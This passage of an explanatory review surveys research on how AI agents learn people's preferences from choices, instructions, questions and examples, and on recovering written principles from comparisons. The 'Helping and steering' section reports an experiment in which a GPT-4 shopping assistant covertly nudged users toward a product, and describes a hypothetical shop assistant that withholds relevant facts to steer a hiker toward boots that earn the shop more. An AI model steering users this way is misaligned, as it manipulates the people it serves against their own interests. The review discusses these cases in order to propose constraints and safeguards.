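Now cut both chances to a quarter of what they were, so that she chooses between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

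0.25 × u(3) > 0.2 × u(4),

so she should still prefer the $3. Many people switch to the $4 instead, which economists call the common ratio effect. The students in Haifa who read the problems showed this pattern, as most took the sure 3 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4 in the second.

The common consequence effect is similar. Compare a sure $3 with a gamble that offers a 20% chance of $4, a 75% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options contain a 75% chance of $3. If that part pays nothing instead, the choice is between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Under expected utility theory, changing a part that both options share should not change anyone's preference, but it often does. The French economist Maurice Allais drew attention to such violations in 1953.

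In Ellis and Huang's first set of problems, each person had four chances to show one of these effects or its reverse. A quarter showed none, about half showed one or two, and 23% showed three or four. The table gives the accuracy that their fitted model implies.

| Number of effects | Agent with the choices | Agent with the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 77% | 1 point |
| 2 | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
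| 4 | 68% | 61% | 7 points |

Both agents did worse as the number of effects rose. Careless answers may explain some of this decline, since they would produce such effects by accident and would be hard to predict. But the difference between the agents grew, whereas it would have shrunk if people had also answered the new problems at random, because both agents would have moved toward 50%.

Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to explain how she values different sums of money. Someone who follows prospect theory would also have to explain how she weights probabilities, for example that she pays a lot for certainty but barely distinguishes a 20% chance from a 25% chance. Few people would think to write that down, though their choices reflect it.

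The design of the experiment may also have contributed. Six of the first 13 problems and six of the new ones tested for these effects. An agent that had seen a person switch in the first set could expect a similar switch in the second, without understanding why. To get the same result with an instruction, the person would have had to notice the switch herself and decide that she wanted the agent to copy it.

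### Do people know which method suits them?

The agent with the choices was more accurate for 46% of people and the agent with the instruction for 28%. For the other 27%, they were equally accurate.

Before making their last set of choices, participants also decided whether an agent acting for them should use their instruction or their choices. Excluding those for whom the two agents tied, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, so the problem was their expectations. On average, those who picked the agent that used their instruction expected it to work better for them, but it worked worse. Those who picked the agent that used their choices were right on average, but they greatly overestimated its advantage.

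The test could hardly have detected good judgement, so these figures are weak evidence that people are poor judges. The two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the problems, or about three per person, and the average advantage of 3.4 points means that the agent with the choices was right in roughly 57% of the disagreements. With a 57% chance of being right in each of three disagreements, it would be right more often than the other agent only about 60% of the time. So even someone who knew for certain that this agent was better for her in the long run would seem to have picked the wrong one about 40% of the time.

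Among people for whom the two agents were not equally accurate, 56% picked the more accurate one. If they had all picked the agent given their choices, 62% would have had the more accurate one. For decisions like these, a developer would do slightly better by using choices for everyone than by letting each person decide.

Developers can also give an agent both kinds of information. When the two kinds led to different predictions in Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute this difference to how the two companies train their models, but they did not test that explanation. Claude's tendency to follow the instruction was probably a disadvantage in this experiment, unless it could tell when the instruction was right. An explicit instruction may still deserve priority in real use, where ignoring it could mean doing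 something the person has forbidden.

### When telling works better

The lottery experiment asked people to describe preferences that they may never have put into words. Language has a clearer advantage when a person knows a rule and only has to pass it on. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Show or tell?* with pairs of people playing an online game.

In the game, one player, the learner, collected coloured shapes worth plus or minus one point. Each shape was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which gives eight types. The other player, the teacher, could see the points but couldn't collect anything. After each of ten rounds, half of the teachers sent the learner a written message, and the other half replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learners had to give the value of all eight types.

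Sumers and colleagues also varied the rule that decided the points. A simple rule, such as "blue shapes are good", depended on one feature. A more complicated one might make solid pink and hollow blue shapes good and all others bad. In the first experiment, with 416 people, language worked better overall, and its advantage grew as the rules got more complicated. Their fitted model implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the most complicated.

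The number of possible rules helps explain why. With eight types that can each be good or bad, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A learner who has seen the value of five types must still guess among 2³, or 8, rules, and people who learned from demonstrations tended to guess one that was too simple. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that only triangles were good. The message "solid pink and hollow blue" gives the value of all eight types, including those the learner has never seen anyone collect.

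Telling works only if the teacher and learner share words for the features that matter. In a second experiment with 568 people, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. They had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which helped only in that round. Their learners did much worse than those whose teachers could name the features. Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations, since a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what they have in common.

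With the intermediate rules, teachers rated demonstrating as easy, but learners rated working out the rule as hard. When the teacher wrote messages and could see the features, both rated the game as easy.

Simulations with artificial teachers and learners in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) showed a similar pattern. Demonstration worked better for relatively easy tasks and language for harder ones.

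The teachers in Sumers and colleagues' experiment could see on the screen which objects were good, and the features had everyday names. The people who wrote lottery instructions had to work out the rule behind their own attitude to risk, and there may have been no ordinary word for it. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Telling an AI system suits requirements that people already know and can name, such as a budget, a deadline or a medical condition. If they recognise a preference only when they see the options, such as how much extra they would pay for a shorter flight, they can show it by choosing.

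Even a teacher who knows everything can leave gaps when using language. In a game from an earlier paper by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, also called *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately told learners about the most valuable objects, pink circles, but only later, if at all, mentioned that triangles were worthless. The traveller who asks for the cheapest flight makes a similar omission.

Sumers and colleagues studied people learning artificial rules with clear answers. They point out that people often teach music, dance, cooking and sport by demonstration, even though all four have extensive vocabularies. Tastes may be more like these skills than like the rules in the study.

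### Choices that people make in order to teach

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, people moved through a grid with coloured tiles. Some just did the task, while others tried to show an observer how the tiles worked. The second group visited a greater variety of safe tiles and revisited places an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the first group. This gives an observer more information, but an AI system that mistook it for ordinary behaviour might conclude that people like returning to the same places.

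Ellis and Huang's participants knew that their first 13 choices would inform an agent. These choices affected participants' bonuses only through the agent's decisions, so people had a reason to choose in a way that would teach it well. Choices made without any thought of instructing an agent, such as old flight bookings, may be less informative.

### Differences in the ability to instruct

Some people write much better instructions than others. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had each participant write one instruction for an AI agent buying a used Toyota and one for an agent selling it. The seller could get $18,000 by trading the car in, and the buyer could get a similar one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal would create $4,000 for the two sides to share. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and their bonus depended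 on how much of the $4,000 their agents won.

Everyone therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste or attitude to risk should not have affected the results. Outcomes in *Agentic Interactions* still varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated directly, even though every agent had the same abilities. According to Imas and colleagues, a numerical summary of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in outcomes. The writers' personal characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about these characteristics.

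Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". They expect it to become a new source of inequality, since people who lack it will get worse deals from the same technology. Better language models made little difference to the results.

The experiment doesn't separate the ability to communicate from the ability to negotiate. An agent may do badly because it misunderstands a sound strategy or because it follows a poor one. An online competition at MIT in February 2025 suggests that poor strategies are common. According to MIT Sloan, many participants assumed that a ruthless agent would get the best deal, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than friendly ones. An agent that learned from these people's own behaviour might not do better, because someone with a mistaken idea of how to bargain may also bargain badly.

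Both studies concern instructions with a measurable goal. A bad instruction about personal preferences is harder to notice, because there is no sale price to show that the agent did poorly. Someone who receives an acceptable holiday plan may never learn that a better instruction would have produced one she loved.

### How the agent responds to stated odds and past outcomes

An agent can also introduce its own error, even if it has learned what the person wants. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested whether language models choose differently when they receive a list of past payoffs instead of stated odds. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of options, such as a sure 3,500 or an 80% chance of 5,000. One format stated the probabilities, and the other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, drawn from the same odds. The models answered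 each question ten times, in versions with gains and losses and with the options in either order.

Ge and colleagues compared the answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. The leading models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, chose much as this chooser would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, which lack this training, had correlations below 0.5. Neither group chose much like the human participants.

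Switching to payoff histories moved conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat much further from the choices that maximise expected value. Leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed far less, although smaller open-weight reasoning models often changed a lot. The human participants instead came closer to maximising expected value when they saw histories.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a formula with a "decisiveness" parameter, which measures how reliably a model picks the option it values more. A value near 0 means the model chooses almost at random, and the highest value allowed was 1,000. When given histories, the three leading reasoning models scored at least 100 for both gains and losses, while the four conversational models scored no more than 39. Ge and colleagues caution that these estimates are rough because the questions came from only three pairs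 of options.

Sampling error may explain part of the effect, since a model that correctly averaged 20 payoffs could still pick the option with the lower expected value. Many models chose better with 100 payoffs than with 20, which is consistent with this explanation. But the reasoning models read the same kind of histories and changed much less, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the two groups.

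The models read each history all at once and did not have to explore or remember anything. This is closer to reading someone else's record of draws than to deciding from experience, which is why Ge and colleagues call the result a description-history gap. Even if models and people behaved similarly, the causes could be different.

The models were also choosing for themselves, not for a person whose preferences they had learned, so the study doesn't show how often the format would change a decision that an agent makes for someone else. Ellis and Huang's comparison avoids the problem because both of their agents read stated odds, and they ran Claude with step-by-step reasoning switched on. In ordinary use, an agent might read that 10% of flights on a route arrive late, or find a list of recent arrival times. If it books a different flight when it sees the list, the traveller's preferences have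 not changed, and a better instruction or more examples of her choices might not fix the error. Developers can check for this error by giving an agent the same decision in both formats, and with the options in either order, to see whether its choice changes.

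## Can an AI system help people form preferences they do not yet have?

An AI system can probably help people form preferences by showing them examples and explaining features they know little about. The direct evidence comes from two small studies without comparison groups. In simulated shopping conversations, leading language models gave too little of this help. Such help can also influence which preferences people form.

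A traveller who dislikes long layovers may forget to rule them out, but her earlier bookings could reveal the preference. Someone buying her first hiking boots may have no preference about tread depth, and she has to form one before her instructions or purchases can reveal it.

### Systems that ask questions

The approach grew out of attempts to make instructions easier to give. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model questions a person, uses each answer to choose the next question, and then predicts her decisions from the conversation.

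Researchers tested GPT-4 with 388 people on three topics: which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. For five minutes, the model asked some participants to judge examples it had made up, or to answer yes-or-no or open questions. Others wrote an instruction instead. The researchers then measured how much probability the model gave to each person's actual answers in new cases.

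Questioning people led to better predictions than their written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the sample was too small to establish the difference for the moral question. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing an instruction. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted a specific address ending in .edu, which his rule had left out.

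In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) added a statistical method for choosing the most informative question. If a system already has strong evidence that someone wants a cheap boot, for example, asking about price would add little information. This method outperformed earlier ones in their user studies. The best kind of question may also change during a conversation. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), people choosing between possible replies from a recommendation system mostly favoured questions about attributes early on and questions about particular items later.

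Questions like these work only if people can answer them. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which tone. She rejects one draft as too emotional and the next as too distant, and only then realises that she wants something restrained but revealing.

To train models for such cases, the researchers built simulated users whose wishes run from general to specific. A simulated user might start by wanting a poem about an animal, then discover that the animal should be a pet, and then that it should be a cat. The simulated user can ask only for what it has already discovered. The model earns a reward for each new discovery it prompts, whether with a question or a draft. In a study with 75 crowdworkers, the trained model left people more satisfied with their conversations and helped them finish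 writing tasks faster than the comparison models did. This suggests that the training is useful, but satisfaction and speed are only indirect evidence that people formed new preferences.

### Search, experience and credence features

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) propose that different preferences need different kinds of help. They adapt a distinction from the economics of information, which sorts a product's features by what a buyer needs in order to judge them.

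| Kind of feature | What a person needs before she can state a preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Only a question | Price |
| Experience | A look at some options | The style of a collar |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell |

A feature's kind can vary from person to person. An experienced hiker can say at once how deep a tread she wants, while a beginner may first need someone to explain what tread depth does.

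The model is closer to Slovic's work on constructed preferences than to research on the description-experience gap. It neither depends on the gap nor explains it, because looking at pictures of two boots is not what that research means by a decision from experience.

In the model, a person's preference state S is the set of features on which she has formed a view. It grows after each message from the AI system:

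new S = old S + features that the message raised with a suitable kind of help.

Asking people a question is enough to learn their preference about a search feature, but they need examples to form a preference about an experience feature and an explanation to form one about a credence feature. Examples and explanations also work for search features.

### Buying a pair of boots

Suppose a first-time hiker asks for boots in size 39 that cost less than 150. The table shows how a helpful conversation might go.

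| Turn | What the system does | What she can say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which colour and what lug depth she wants | She wants brown, but she doesn't know what lugs are |
| 2 | Shows her a low boot and a high one | She prefers the high one, although she had no view before seeing them |
| 3 | Explains that lugs are the raised blocks on the sole, and that deep ones grip better in mud | She will be walking on muddy forest paths, so she wants deep lugs |
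| 4 | Explains that boots of the same length can be narrow or wide | Her running shoes pinch, so she wants a wide boot |
| 5 | Asks whether she would pay slightly more for a boot that meets all these requirements | She would pay up to 170 |

Colour and budget are search features for her, height is an experience feature, and lug depth and width are credence features. Asking about lug depth in the first turn achieved nothing because she needed the explanation first.

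The system can use her new preferences to search for boots, and she can use them to choose from what it finds. Suppose she had never learned about width, and the system recommended two boots that differed only in width. They would look equally good to her, and she would have a 50% chance of picking the one that fits.

### A study of 25 shoppers

Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas with 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater with the help of an AI system. Each person answered questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then had another chance to answer.

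Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People went on to state a preference after 85% of requests for examples and 75% of requests for explanations.

The results support the idea that many shoppers can't answer every question straight away. They are weaker evidence that the examples and explanations created the preferences. The study had no group that just heard the question again, and it counted any written preference as a success, even if the person would have changed her mind a minute later. People also chose which kind of help they received, so we can't tell from the study whether examples work better than explanations. The researchers recruited a small, mostly young sample by word of mouth.

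### How well do current models do this?

To test AI systems, Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers, each based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. Each shopper has a target item, the last one the real person bought or rated highly, but at first she knows only a few of the features she wants. A model can talk to her for up to five turns. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. She picks one, and the model succeeds if it is the target.

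None of the five models succeeded with more than 56% of shoppers in any of the three catalogues. GPT-5.2 reached 56% for clothes but only 21% for films and 6% for books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation.

A further test helps to separate the two causes of that fall. In it, the shopper could state a preference for any feature as soon as the model raised it. The table shows the average success rate across the three catalogues for three of the models. The other two often failed for technical reasons even when they received every preference at the start.

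| Model | All preferences given | Shopper can answer any question | Some features need examples or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 57% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 30% | 19% |

Claude's score fell from 94.3% to 27.6%. It lost 43 points because it had to learn the preferences in a short conversation, and another 24 because some of them needed examples or explanations. The total drop therefore overstates the effect of unformed preferences on Claude. GPT-5.2 lost 6 and 29 points, respectively, for the same two reasons.

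The models' instructions summarised the three kinds of feature, but none of the models explained technical features without being asked. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. The models showed examples, but often described them incompletely. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with full ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Better communication could therefore help without a more capable model, and newer models may already do better.

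The benchmark may not reflect how real shoppers behave. A language model played the shoppers and also judged which features each message had raised, and its judgments were correct for only 74% of questions. The researchers sorted features into the three kinds by comparing each person's past choices with the whole catalogue. This method classified a book's author as a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, although most real readers can name an author they like without an explanation.

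The simulated shoppers also form each preference after a single message and never change it. Real people may need several examples, or may abandon a preference when they see what they would have to give up for it. *HorizonBench* (2026), another benchmark, uses simulated people whose preferences change over time.

### Interfaces that prompt people for preferences

An AI system can also invite people to form preferences without holding a conversation. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied software that generates a small app, such as a planner or a study guide, for a person's task and marks parts she might want to change. A mark could be a question, a set of alternatives, an empty slot or a rough sketch.

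Twelve people each used the software for three tasks. They saw 330 marks and acted on 139 of them (42%). Afterwards, they rated whether each of 169 preferences had already been on their mind or had emerged when they saw the mark, and said that 63% had emerged then. One participant explained that without the alternatives, they would probably have been satisfied with the original version.

This is direct evidence about how people experienced forming a preference, but it relies on their memory of what they were thinking, and people have limited insight into their own judgements. The study also had no comparison group using the same software without marks, so we can't tell how many of these preferences would have formed anyway.

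The new preferences seemed to depend heavily on what was on the screen. When people acted on a preference at a mark, they picked one of the alternatives offered 79% of the time. They showed no tendency to repeat their choice when a similar decision came up in a different session, although there were only six comparable pairs. People may have discovered what suited each task or picked the most appealing option in front of them.

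### Helping and steering

If people form preferences in response to what a system shows them, the system can influence which preferences they form. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) develops this objection. Developers usually judge an AI system by how well it satisfies people's preferences. But a system that helps create those preferences can succeed either by giving people what they want or by leading them to want what it gives them, and a measure of satisfaction alone can't distinguish between the two.

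Suppose a shop earns more from waterproof boots. Its AI system shows the hiker three waterproof pairs and explains why dry feet matter, but never mentions width. She decides she wants waterproof boots, buys a pair and rates the conversation highly. Everything the system told her was true, and she got the kind of boot she said she wanted, but different facts might have led her to one that fitted better.

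The benchmark and the simulations in *DiscoverLLM* can't detect this problem because the researchers decide in advance what each simulated user will turn out to want. A model may or may not help the user discover those preferences, but it can't change them. *DiscoverLLM* acknowledges this limitation.

Kanwal and Tran don't think AI systems can avoid influencing preferences, and they argue that such influence is not always bad. Teachers and public health campaigns also try to change what people want. They propose five constraints instead:

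- The system should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- She should still approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- The system should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

They express the third constraint by comparing the person's preferences with those she would have developed under some baseline:

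Σ d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ B,

where θₜ stands for her expected preferences at time t with the system, θₜ⁰ for those under the baseline, d for the distance between the two, and B for the permitted total. A second limit applies to the distance at each step.

Whether an explanation counts as influence depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no help at all, the hiker never forms a view about width, so even a useful explanation of width counts as influence. If the baseline is advice from an independent expert, the same explanation might not count as influence, while leaving it out would count against the shop's system. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education, but they leave open which baseline to use in general, how to measure preferences, and where to set the limits. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether the constraints work.

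Experiments show that an AI system can steer people while asking what they want. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 asked people about their preferences and nudged them toward one of two products. The paper estimates that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product.

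Li and colleagues looked for a similar influence and found none. People who had answered GPT-4's questions judged the test cases much as did people who had written their own instructions. But each group had only 20 to 30 people, so a change in any one answer would have been noticeable only if it was about 20 percentage points or more. The model also had no instruction to favour particular answers. The result suggests that a short, neutral conversation need not shift people's views noticeably. This is compatible with the shopping experiment, where the steering was deliberate.

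### Possible safeguards

One possible safeguard is to show people varied examples before asking what they prefer. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) studied a method in which people see the levels an attribute can take before they evaluate particular options, to limit the effect of whichever options happen to be on offer. The hiker, for example, would see narrow and wide boots at several prices before the system asked about any one pair, which would make it harder to steer her by showing only expensive boots. This would not help with a feature the system never mentioned, and including a feature in a recommendation tool can by itself make it count for more in what people buy.

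A system can also keep alternatives visible after it has made a suggestion. In an earlier study of ten people by Kim and colleagues, participants found it hard to imagine changes to an interface that looked finished, and one said that a plainer version would have felt easier to change. In the study with marks, people welcomed the marks they ignored about as much as those they used, partly because seeing an alternative confirmed that they preferred what they had. Visible alternatives therefore seem to help people question a default. They protect less against a biased menu, since most people picked from the alternatives they saw. A box for writing one's own request helps only those who can think of something missing from the menu.

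People who can reconsider a preference later can reject it if they formed it under pressure or without enough information. The hiker might return her boots after a week, or ask a different adviser about them. Many of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students revised their answers when an interviewer pointed out inconsistencies, so people do sometimes change their minds when given the chance.

A person who looks back on a decision may judge it by preferences that the AI system has already changed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed about 980 people who talked to an AI system for 28 days. The share who would prefer to discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal conversations and by 9.5 points among those free to talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned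 to other topics.

Some of these people may have learned that talking to an AI system suited them, while others may have grown dependent on it. A month later, both groups could say they were happy with the change. Their approval would be more convincing if they knew what the system had left out and had spent time away from it before they answered.

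## Can general rules be recovered from judgements about particular cases?

A language model can turn people's choices into written rules that predict some of their other choices but miss many. Quite different lists of rules can also predict equally well. People change their criteria while they judge cases, so there may be no finished set of rules to recover.

Developers want general rules that people can read and argue about. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than crowdworkers' choices. But choices contain information that people leave out of their rules, such as the traveller's dislike of long layovers. A reward model can use this information, but it produces only a score. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude wrote useful instructions from a person's 13 lottery choices, so a language model can sometimes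 put choices into words. The task is harder when the choices come from many people and cover many subjects.

### From choices to written principles

In a training method called constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked in the opposite direction. They started with comparisons in which someone had preferred one response to another, and looked for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of these choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

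1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and records whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is not relevant.
4. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.
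5. A language model reads the finished list and predicts choices that played no part in writing it.

Suppose someone prefers a three-line answer about train times to a three-paragraph one. The model might generate the principles "choose the shorter response" and "choose the response that gives the departure time first". If the first principle picks the preferred response in 50 of 100 comparisons, picks the other response in 30 and doesn't apply to 20, its score is 50 minus 30, or 20. The second applies only to questions about timetables, so the program discards it.

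Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a public data set of 648 comparisons, using 65 to write the principles and another 65 to test them. Even without the principles, GPT-4o matched most of the human choices, so a list of principles could hardly improve its predictions. The researchers therefore ran another test with every choice reversed, so that GPT-4o's default answers would usually be wrong. It matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. When they used 324 comparisons for each part, the figures were 34% and 61%. This is good evidence that the lists contained information about the choices. However, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists.

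The method can also reveal influences that people might not mention. In PRISM, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of comparisons and matched people's choices in 58% of those. A preference for numbered lists applied to 18% and matched their choices in 72% of those. Both results fit Chen and colleagues' finding that people in PRISM rewarded length and lists. But probably nobody followed a rule to choose overly long answers. As Findeis and colleagues acknowledge, the principle matches the choices but may not be the reason for them.

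They also wrote lists for two individuals, based on only 9 and 12 comparisons. Each list improved predictions of that person's choices but not of the other person's. The researchers had too few comparisons to set any aside, so they tested each list only on the choices it came from and can't tell whether it would predict new ones.

### Why different lists can fit equally well

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used the method with six language models on three data sets. On PRISM, DeepSeek V3.1 correctly predicted 65.7% of 400 unseen choices using the list it had written, and GPT-4o mini predicted 66.0% using its own. The lists had little in common. DeepSeek's included showing that one understands the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical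 advice about cash flow. The researchers picked this pair because the accuracies were so close, so the example shows that very different lists can predict about equally well, but not how often this happens.

Different rules can fit the same judgements because good qualities often go together. If the preferred answer is both longer and more specific in every comparison, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more specific answer" both fit. Only a comparison between a long, vague answer and a short, specific one could distinguish between these rules, so more comparisons of the original kind would not help.

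Two equally accurate lists can also predict different choices. Each list here was wrong about roughly a third of the choices, but not necessarily the same third. In principle, two lists that are each right 66% of the time could disagree on as many as 68% of comparisons.

When no principle in a list fits a case, the model applying the list has to use its own judgement, so two unhelpful lists may score about the same. Clifford and colleagues built each list by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved predictions on the training comparisons, until they had 30. Many of these principles were very narrow. In the list DeepSeek wrote for AlpacaEval, half applied to no more than about two of the 520 training comparisons. The median principle was right every time in training but only 60% of the time on new comparisons.

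A developer can sometimes choose between two lists by asking people about cases where the lists lead to different answers. Clifford and colleagues similarly suggest that people review the comparisons where predictions are unstable before anyone uses the data for training.

### A list of principles is not yet a rule

Even a single list can lead to different decisions when its principles conflict. For example, one principle may favour a detailed answer and another a brief one. Clifford and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which principle matters more. They also tried refining the principles by discarding weak ones early and having the model rewrite others after seeing where they succeeded and failed. The refined principles often contain exceptions, such as preferring specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity". The table shows the average accuracy on unseen choices.

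| Who or what decides | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| A majority vote of the principles that apply | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Using the same list of original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of comparisons. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78% and almost eliminated the difference in accuracy. This is encouraging because anyone can check how a majority vote produced its result, whereas a language model's decisions may be influenced by preferences that are not on the list.

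A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, which is also easy to check if the tree is small. But a small tree can't reproduce a majority vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that for an odd number of principles, d, the tree needs at least

2^((d − 1)/2)

endpoints. With 29 principles, that is 16,384, far too many for a person to read.

The wording of a principle also leaves room for interpretation. When two models both marked an original principle as applying to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. When the same model repeated the task, it gave the same answer 81% of the time. Some of the disagreement between models was therefore ordinary inconsistency, but some came from reading the principle differently. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73%.

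### Criteria that change while people grade

This assumes that people judged the cases by fixed criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people may still be working out their criteria as they judge. Nine professionals who build products with language models used a tool for checking a model's output while the researchers watched. In the main task, the model had to extract names, such as those of companies, from 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for judging the rest automatically.

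Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output containing something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those where most entries were proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet contained only "#Nike". Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful, but grading first did not stop people from refining their criteria later.

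Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They suspect that criteria may never fully settle, because the criteria depend partly on which outputs people see. Their sessions lasted only about an hour, so they could not test this.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after viewing outputs. It raises the question of whether they had discovered something they cared about in general or were just reacting to those particular outputs. The difference matters because a rule written in response to one model's mistakes may be of little use for another.

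Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 10-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall change. Individual ratings were much less stable. A person's rating would have had to change by more than 4.4 points for us to be confident that the change was more than random variation. The importance people gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed about the same.

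Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of inconsistent ratings than of drifting standards. They also don't test criteria drift directly, because participants used the same eight qualities throughout and could not add or redefine any.

The evidence for criteria drift therefore comes mainly from small observational studies, but it is a good reason not to finalise rules before looking at cases. A developer could draft some rules, have people judge cases, revise the rules and then recheck the earlier judgements. The revised rules would still need a test on new cases, since people can fit their rules too closely to the examples they have seen. People should also explain their revisions, because someone who relaxes a rule from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" may have realised that it was too strict, or may have become used to the model's mistakes. *Who's Keeping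 Score?* (2026) also points out that discovering criteria is not enough, because people still have to combine them into rules that cover every case.

### A public exercise with concrete cases

OpenAI used concrete cases to consult the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, but they did not have to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. They also scored criteria that the researchers had written and added their own.

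OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so the 80% figure doesn't purely measure support for the document.

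The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

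Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside OpenAI's safety policy and practical constraints. OpenAI adopted some changes for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Participants had judged each conversation separately, so someone who was happy for a model to write one persuasive political message had not necessarily considered the effect of millions of such messages.

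OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing investment.

### A public exercise with general statements

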